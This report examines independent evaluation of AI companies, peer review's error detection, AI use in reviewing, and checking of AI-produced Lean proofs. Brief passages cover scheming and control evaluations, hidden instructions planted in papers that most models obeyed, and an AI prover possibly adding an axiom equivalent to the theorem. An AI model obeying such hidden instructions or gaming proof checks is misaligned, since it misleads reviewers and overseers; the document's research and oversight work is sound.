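In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic acted first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

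In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the three as Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has its own scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them.

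| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four organisations and must approve each member of Transluce's team |
| Payment | METR accepts none | METR and Transluce accept none; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to an agreed scope; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
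| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The staff of these organisations did not build the models, so they meet the most basic requirement of technical independence. Transluce can also use some of its own tools and tests. Managerial independence is weaker, especially at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which METR will set its own priorities, but only within one training run, OpenAI's largest so far that used reinforcement learning. In this first phase, METR would have no access to another run if a problem arose there.

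Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI and Transluce plan to arrange broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Refusing payment removes the most obvious financial pressure. METR runs on donations and takes no compensation for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies supply access and free use of their models. METR still needs the companies' cooperation to do this work, so a company could punish an unwelcome report by withdrawing access. Transluce has some protection during its pilot because it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will publicly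 report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

Other arrangements are less financially independent. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. At OpenAI, Goodfire will write mainly for the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

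Redaction has already limited what readers can check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, even though METR thought it could be interpreted in several ways.

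OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research also restricts what Apollo may publish from its conversations with employees. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, either OpenAI must formally attest to the information or Apollo must be able to establish it independently. This could protect readers from office rumour, and a company may hesitate to attest to a false statement. But it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of warnings like the one Thiokol's engineers gave. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to attest, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

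*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety argument is weak, since publishing that finding would not give anyone a way to attack the system.

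Under IEEE 1012, findings should reach a programme's managers unaltered. Transluce's agreement comes close to this, since the board's safety committee receives the unredacted report. But the standard was written for organisations that commission a review to protect themselves. A dangerous internal model at an AI company may harm people outside the company, who will see only the redacted report. They will learn nothing from it about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release.

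Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. Anthropic chose METR, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the company can revoke whatever authority it has granted. Gyges also points to METR's small staff and to METR's disclosure that some staff members have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Rules for financial auditors would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest.

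These are good reasons to want stronger safeguards, but METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) published a review which found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. A reviewer under the producer's control would probably not have published that. However, we can't tell from one critical review how METR would behave if its findings threatened a major release.

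Banking also suggests how reviewers could be funded by the companies they review without being influenced by them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its income from those banks, but it sets the fees and the banks can't withhold them. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

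### Whether distance costs too much expertise

The best argument against strict independence is that insiders know the system best. An outside reviewer has to learn how it works, usually from the people who built it, and may end up checking their description of the system instead of the system itself.

An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not scheme against the company shows how reviewers who are independent of a producer can be left guessing about what they are reviewing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a team of six who each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the team worked from published documents. It had no description of the full system, so it could not tell whether the claim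 covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. It did not know which teams would use the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant all of Google. It also lacked the documents in which engineers would normally identify hazards and estimate risks.

Working more closely with a company can give reviewers more evidence, but the company may control what they see or publish. For an earlier review of Anthropic's risk assessment, METR received internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic supplied all of this evidence and could in principle have left out whatever contradicted its case. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared private information and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so METR could run its own tests. METR still needed the companies' approval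 to publish any of their private information.

The 737 MAX case suggests that expertise and independence are both necessary but need not belong to the same person. Boeing's employees had the expertise, and some of them knew about the ten-second response, but they were poorly placed to act against the company. The FAA had the authority to act but lacked the information. Requiring insiders to hand over their hazard analyses and test results, and having outsiders decide what to do with them, would use both the insiders' expertise and the outsiders' independence, but only if the outsiders were skilled enough to notice what was missing.

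Independent assessment is harder in AI than in aviation because outsiders have fewer agreed tests to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify cleanly, and that the evidence should therefore be public for more people to examine. Publishing it would reduce reliance on a few approved assessors, though some of it could help competitors or criminals.

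## Scientific peer review as a way of finding errors

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it asks other researchers in the field to assess it, usually without pay. These peer reviewers seldom work for the authors and can recommend rejecting the paper. Researchers have measured how well reviewers find errors by deliberately adding some to papers.

### What peer reviewers check

*The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (2026) describes how an editor at a typical journal screens each manuscript and picks reviewers, who assess it separately and recommend whether to publish it. The editor then decides, often after asking for a revision. Some journals give reviewers different jobs. At JAMA Network Open, editors look for at least one reviewer for a study's content and another for its statistics, according to *Peer Review in a General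 Medical Research Journal*.

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, which review thousands of papers at once. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 procedure at NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, read the reviewers' reports, the authors' reply and the discussion that followed, then recommended a decision. Other chairs compared recommendations across papers and decided the borderline cases.

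NeurIPS asked reviewers to assess each paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance, and to give it an overall score from 1 to 10. Reviewers also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and only a 5 meant they had carefully checked the mathematics and other details. A reviewer could admit to not having checked these carefully and still choose the middle rating, "fairly confident".

Peer reviewers normally judge the manuscript as written. They seldom reanalyse the raw data, run the code or look up every reference, and have little time to do so. In one trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, reviewers without special training spent an average of 109 minutes on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Looking up 50 references at a minute each would take almost half that time. A reviewer can notice a biased way of assigning patients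 to treatments if it is described in the manuscript, but can't tell from the manuscript that the researchers did something different from what they described.

Many conferences hide reviewers' names, which protects them from the authors. That protection failed at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) while reviewers were discussing its 2026 papers. In *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, ICLR's organisers write that someone exploited a fault in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers restored the scores from before the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair.

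### How many planted errors reviewers find

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues reported sending a made-up paper with ten major errors to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of the errors on average. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* notes that 68% did not realise that the made-up paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

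Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ was about to publish. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, reports that 221 of the 420 people they approached sent back a review. The reviewers found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Godlee and colleagues published the full results in 1998.

In the largest of these experiments, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors, over several months. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the errors.

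Hiding the authors' names from reviewers did not help. Journals also call this blinding, although reviewers may still see each other's verdicts. Smith, who edited the BMJ at the time, writes that one early study found that it improved reviews, but three larger ones, including Godlee's, found no improvement. Between a third and a half of the reviewers could still tell who the authors were. Hiding names may reduce favouritism towards famous authors, but that is a different problem from missing errors.

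Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors for a while. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned the BMJ reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. On the next paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 of the nine errors and the self-taught group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. About six months later, the differences were no longer statistically significant. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

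Adding a specialist may work better than training generalists. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes a randomised trial in which papers were better when editors added a methods expert as a reviewer. Suggesting a checklist to the ordinary reviewers had no significant effect.

These experiments probably understate what reviewers noticed because, as Schroter and colleagues point out, a reviewer who has found enough faults to reject a paper may stop listing them. Even among the untrained reviewers, 76% correctly recommended rejecting the second paper. Reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study, which could have made them either more or less careful.

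But a paper with nine major errors is easy to reject. If reviewers have an independent 30% chance of catching each error, only 4% of reviewers will miss all nine. If the paper has a single major error, 70% will miss it. Three independent reviewers would all miss that error 34% of the time, and three real reviewers would all miss it more often, because reviewers tend to find the same errors. In the 2008 study, more than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection noticed the biased assignment of patients to groups, so they must have found most of the other errors much less often.

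Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, but reviewers do not seem to find real ones more reliably. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

### When two committees judge the same paper

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. When Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted the same share of papers at random. This is a kappa of about 0.34. In both years, each committee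 rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Much of this disagreement was about taste. After correcting for some reviewers giving higher scores than others, Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half of the remaining variation in scores to opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. The chair stood by the original decision in 45% and preferred the other committee's decision in only 7%.

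Some disagreements arose because one committee had missed an error. Chairs described cases where the other committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. NeurIPS accepted disputed papers unless they had a fatal flaw, and rejected four of them (2%) for that reason. That figure leaves out lesser flaws and any flaw that both committees missed.

The experiments therefore measured how consistently NeurIPS selects papers, and provided little evidence about what share of errors its reviewers catch. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and so always agree but choose badly.

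Disagreement can also come from unclear instructions. In 2021, one set of reviewers flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical concerns and the other set flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. If each flag were counted as an error found, capture–recapture would estimate that 169 papers had ethical problems, almost a fifth of the total. It is more likely that, as Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest, reviewers were unsure what to flag.

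### More papers and invented references

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to ICLR rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026. Growth does not necessarily make decisions less consistent. NeurIPS committees disagreed no more in 2021 than in 2014, although the conference had grown more than fivefold. Since then, however, language models have made it easy to produce something that looks like a research paper, even for people who cannot check its claims.

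Some papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 contained invented references (Fortune, 2026). Some altered the title or authors of a real paper, while others were plainly false, with authors such as "John Smith" and "Jane Doe". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed 100 of these references and classed 66 as complete fabrications. Reviewers missed them even though NeurIPS had told them to flag invented references.

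An invented reference resembles a planted error because anyone can establish that the cited work doesn't exist. Invented references still can't be used to calculate a catch rate, since nobody knows how many other papers reviewers stopped because of them. The NeurIPS board told Fortune that even if 1.1% of papers contained incorrect references, working out the implications would take much more effort. A false reference doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong, but it suggests that the authors did not read what their AI model wrote, which is a good reason to examine the rest of the paper more closely.

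Fabricated citations may be much rarer in medicine. Litman's *Reader response* summarises an audit of biomedical papers from 2023 to 2026, which found 4,046 fabricated citations among 97.1 million references, or one in 24,000. The audit covered only references with an identifier from PubMed, a medical database, so it would have missed any invented reference without one.

Software can look for invented references in every submission, and ICLR has started to use it. For the 2026 conference, a program checked references against bibliographic databases and web search results. It often raised false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore examined the flagged references, and the programme chairs then rechecked all of them by hand. ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it, and authors could appeal.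 This division of work is sensible because the program does the tedious searching that reviewers skip, while people decide whether to accuse an author.

### AI-written papers and reviews

A paper written entirely by AI can get through peer review. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three such papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three scored well enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as it had agreed to do. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than main conferences, and Sakana AI judged that none of the three was good enough for ICLR's main conference. The company also found citation errors in its papers, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong researcher.

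Reviewers use AI too. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a language model had written some of the reviews of his ICLR 2026 submissions, and offered a reward to anyone who could scan all the conference's reviews. Naddaf (2025), in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, reports that Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, then screened 75,800 reviews, classified about 21% as fully AI-generated, and found signs of AI use in more than half.

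That estimate depends on a commercial detector. ICLR's organisers ran two detectors of their own, but considered the technology too unreliable to penalise anyone on its results alone. They told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classified as entirely AI-written, and let the chairs judge their quality.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has firmer evidence about reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. Reviewers could choose a policy that banned language models, choose one that allowed limited use, or accept either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers tested those working under the ban. They hid an instruction in every paper, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The phrases came from a list of 170,000, so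 a reviewer would almost never use both by chance.

The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all the reviews at the conference. These figures are a minimum, because the trap worked mainly on people who gave the file to a language model and pasted in the result. It could not catch anyone who paraphrased the answer or removed the hidden text. Of the 506 people caught, 51 had used a model for more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewer had broken the rule. The organisers did not judge whether the deleted reviews were accurate.

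### The new rules

Conferences now generally hold people responsible for whatever an AI model writes for them. ICLR's 2026 rules, restated in *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* (2025), require authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the output. The Association for Computational Linguistics' *ACL Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References* argues that a fabricated citation compromises the whole document. Desk rejection means refusing a paper without completing the review.

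Conferences and journals differ on how reviewers may use AI. ICML's *LLM Policy* lets reviewers under its permissive option use a model to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. NeurIPS banned reviewers for its 2026 datasets track from using any AI model. In its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS also required people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for minor editing. Medical journals such as JAMA and The Lancet forbid reviewers from entering a manuscript into a language model, because authors submit it in confidence.

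Other rules limit how much reviewers have to read. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* allows each person at most 20 submissions, only one of which may have no author qualified to review for the conference. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no qualified author. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at half the rate of papers by people on its programme committee. The organisers admit that the rule about qualified authors could tempt established researchers to lend their names to papers they did not work on.

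Researchers post papers on the website arXiv without peer review, but since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted survey articles and position papers only if a journal or conference has already reviewed and accepted them. arXiv explained that it was receiving far too many, partly because language models make them quick to write.

A conference can check whether a reference exists, so it can fairly enforce a rule against invented ones. Rules about disclosure and delegated judgement depend mostly on honesty. ICML's trap will also work less well now that reviewers know about it.

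### When reviewers use the same model

A conference assigns several reviewers to each paper so that one may notice an error another missed. If they all take their criticisms from the same AI model, they will miss the same errors, and even different models make many of the same mistakes.

When reviewers use the same model, their reports also become misleading. An area chair will reasonably take an objection more seriously if three reviewers raise it than if one does. If none of them mentions a problem with the proof, the chair may assume that three people found it sound. If the authors used the same model to write the paper, the model may also miss its own mistakes when reviewing it.

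In ICML's tests, most models obeyed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, so an author could exploit this by hiding an instruction to recommend acceptance. The newspaper Nikkei found instructions of this kind in 17 papers on arXiv in 2025. A single hidden instruction could influence every reviewer who pastes the file into a model, though not those who read the paper without AI.

AAAI, another large AI conference, avoided part of the problem by producing AI reviews itself. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference received one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score. The AI reviews replaced no human reviewers. An area chair could therefore treat the AI review as a single opinion, though human reviewers might still have consulted a model privately.

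### Whether AI makes reviews better

The best experiment so far tested AI as a critic of reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 ICLR 2025 reviews for possible AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, an AI system could suggest making vague comments more specific, point to passages that answered the reviewer's questions, or flag rude remarks. The reviewer could ignore this feedback.

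Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their review, while 9% of the comparison group made changes without prompting. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. On average, reviews selected for feedback grew by only 14 words more than the others, although those revised after feedback grew by 80.

This is a form of judgement-first review, but the designers told the system to improve existing comments and not to add new criticisms, so it had little chance of catching an error the reviewer had missed. A clearer review still helps the authors, and may help an area chair see whether an objection is sound.

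AAAI's system did look for errors in papers. Biswas and colleagues used a language model to plant 783 errors in published papers, one at a time. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given a single simple instruction. It found 76% of the errors affecting a paper's correctness, but only 45% of those affecting its significance. These rates are much higher than the 30% at the BMJ, but human reviewers were not tested on the same errors. A language model also judged whether each review had caught the error, and the catch rates were published without a false-alarm rate.

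In 5,834 survey responses, people at the conference rated the AI reviews above human reviews at identifying technical errors and raising new points. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own and to overemphasize minor issues. About 47% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Participation was voluntary, so the answers may not represent everyone.

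AI can also make reviewers more generous. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), an analysis of ICLR reviews that Biswas and colleagues cite, found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. Higher scores could be fairer, but they don't help keep faulty papers from being accepted.

The *NeurIPS 2026 AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment* goes further than the ICLR trial by letting reviewers use AI while they write. It randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with a model they can use freely, or with a model and more guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked. The chairs may prefer a thorough-looking review to one that finds the decisive flaw, so planting errors in some papers would make the results more informative.

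### The case for peer review

After a paper passes peer review, readers can still find errors that reviewers missed, and journals can publish corrections. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* reports that 24 of 127 sampled articles about clinical trials later had at least one erratum. The errata corrected 38 errors, six of them serious enough to affect a study's conclusions.

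Correcting errors after publication works only if somebody reads the paper carefully and the journal responds properly. Retraction Watch's *Journal tags ‘impossible’ case report with short erratum* (2026) describes a report stating that a woman had given written consent for publication, although she died less than two hours after reaching an emergency department. A reader pointed out this contradiction and many others, but the journal left the report in place and added a short erratum. As the number of papers grows, most will probably have fewer careful readers.

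Defenders also argue that finding errors is only part of the job. ICLR's organisers distinguish correctness from significance, and consider the most important purpose of review to be showing researchers which new findings deserve attention. The AAAI system was weakest at judging significance, and survey respondents complained about this most. But human reviewers are not very good at it either. Cortes and Lawrence found that the scores of papers accepted in 2014 did not predict their citations over the next seven years. Among rejected papers, lower scores did predict fewer citations, so reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

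Smith complained in 1997 that there was good evidence of peer review's faults and poor evidence of its benefits, because nobody had compared it with publishing papers unreviewed. The trial of statistical reviewers partly answers this, since it found that an extra expert improves papers. That result supports choosing reviewers with the right skills more than it supports trusting any paper that has passed review. ICLR's organisers note that acceptance also makes research more credible to policymakers and others who cannot assess it themselves. Those readers are the most likely to assume that the reviewers checked every calculation.

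## Expert committees that check AI-produced proofs

Readers who trust a published proof usually assume that a reviewer followed every step. A computer can check the steps of a formal proof, which leaves reviewers more time to check whether the theorem is the one its producer announced. In 2026 AI systems began producing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them, and OpenAI asked outside experts to review some of its results. One group, a committee of five, checked a proof about Yang–Mills theory and published both its findings and its reservations about its own review process.

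### What the computer settles

A small program called the kernel checks proofs written in Lean. In *Lean*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives the example of proving that 3 is odd. A number is odd if it equals 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. The kernel accepts a proof that supplies *k* = 1 and rejects one that supplies *k* = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. Even if a proof has millions of steps, readers only have to trust the kernel, not the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

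*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists questions to ask before believing a theorem is correct because a computer checked it. Buzzard mentions that Lean has had a "soundness bug", a fault that can let a false proof through, and could have more. Programmers have written separate checkers for Lean proofs, and using two protects against a fault in one. This protection is incomplete because separately written programs can contain the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed.

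One of Buzzard's questions is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without finding an error. This can be hard to test. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. He ran them in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but the computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled it there. A producer could in principle tamper with a machine it lends to a reviewer, so a cautious institution might rent its own.

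Code can also compile when part of the proof is missing. An author can write "sorry" in place of a step, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. An author can also add an axiom, an assumption that Lean takes as true without proof. An AI system trained to produce finished proofs might add one that amounts to the theorem itself. Reviewers can catch this easily because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms, so any others on the list need an explanation.

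### Matching the formal statement to the theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state this theorem but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. This makes the formal statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because compiling checks only that the statement is well formed.

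Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed as soon as someone tried. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the code required *c* to be smaller than *a*. Then *a*ⁿ alone would be larger than *c*ⁿ, so the equation could never hold, and a student could prove the statement in a line or two. Lean would accept the proof, and anyone who heard only that a computer had checked it might believe it proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Reviewers should look hardest for extra conditions and weakened conclusions.

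Several of the mismatches that people noticed in 2026 were of this second kind. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that readers of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, worried that Lean had verified a weaker claim than the one in OpenAI's text.

A formal proof may establish a weaker statement than the paper does and still support the main result. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for *n* variables satisfies a list of logical conditions. The hypothesis is that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed positive number *c*. OpenAI's AI found a method in which the exponent is roughly *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which grows more slowly than *n*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time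 Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Any exponent that grows more slowly than *n* refutes the hypothesis, so the difference affects the exact speed of the method but not the announced result.

### The advisory group and the 722 papers

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, reports that the model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group and invited its other members themselves.

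The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, known as AGMAI, whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The members accept no payment, publish their recommendations and offer them to any AI company whose models could have a significant impact on mathematics. According to *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* ("OpenAI creates an advisory group on mathematics") (Сизов, 2026), they can also give advice without being asked, state their views in public and control who joins.

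AGMAI has a good deal of independence but no authority to make decisions for any company. OpenAI also specified that the group would not be responsible for advising on the pace of the company's internal work in mathematics. According to the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), AGMAI's first advisory statement opened by recommending that leading AI companies not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. OpenAI already had many of the results when the group formed, so the advice came too late for those. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 files at once. AHM called this "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

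Buzzard counted 722 papers in the release, around 45% of which came with some Lean code. Only human readers can check the other 400 or so, unless someone formalises them later. By 12 November, three of these had been retracted because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it reflects only errors found in the first five weeks, and most of the papers may have had few careful readers.

None of the retracted papers had Lean code, but a paper can include code without a computer having checked its main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code. (This is fewer than 45% of 722, so he may be counting papers in one place and theorems in the other.) For about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary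 5.4, a result Buzzard considers impressive but different from the conjecture.

OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete. He also has no reason to believe the remaining papers would fail his tests, but nobody had yet run those tests on many of them.

### Three results, three arrangements

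On 26 October OpenAI announced only three results and tried a different way of releasing them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the AI's manuscripts as "raw research data", which people still have to turn into scientific understanding. The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to do this. 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) ("Has OpenAI made good Chen-Ning Yang's old regret?") lists their tasks as understanding the proofs, verifying them, explaining them in terms people can follow, checking which earlier work they cite and deciding how to release the material. The shepherds recommended a different arrangement for each result:

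| | Kakeya conjecture | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Yang–Mills theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Proof in every dimension | Refutation | Proof that the quantum theory exists |
| Who reviews it | Any researchers who organise themselves to do so | A group including three specialists with whom OpenAI arranged to work | A committee of five that OpenAI approached |
| What OpenAI released on 26 October | The AI's proof | The AI's paper and a Lean proof | Neither the written proof nor the Lean proof |
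| Who controlled further release | Nobody, since the proof was public | Nobody, since the proof was public | The committee |

The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, thought OpenAI's result looked well founded but had not checked the Lean proof. His comments appear in IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026) ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs, but researchers are unhappy with how it released them"), which relays interviews by the American technology site The Verge.

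OpenAI asked Russell Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to check whether the AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi were especially well qualified because they had introduced the hypothesis in 1999. In *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the reviewers warned colleagues that their names might appear in connection with the release, and invited others to take part.

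Others did not wait for the official reviewers. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions of the proof, and Anthropic had published its own refutation of the hypothesis. Fortnow had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false, and recommended that readers start with O'Donnell's version. The official reviewers were one of several groups checking the result, so others could still have found an error they missed.

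Critics objected most to the arrangement for Yang–Mills. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Verge that large AI companies already had enough power and should not decide who takes part. He first suggested an open selection process, but conceded that it would probably pick leading scholars anyway. He also asked why OpenAI could not release the proof at the same time as it appointed a group to explain it. Constantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study welcomed the slower pace of three results instead of hundreds, but saw no reason to limit the first look to a few famous scientists.

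AGMAI had warned against this approach the day before the announcement. It argued that giving selected people early access is unnecessary, lets a company borrow their prestige, and risks biased selection and unjustified delay. AGMAI wanted companies to post each result on a public preprint server with its formal proof and an account of how they chose the problem. It also wanted them to provide money and other support for the researchers who interpret the result. OpenAI acknowledged part of the criticism. Pearl quotes it as admitting that choosing the first shepherds "creates asymmetry of information".

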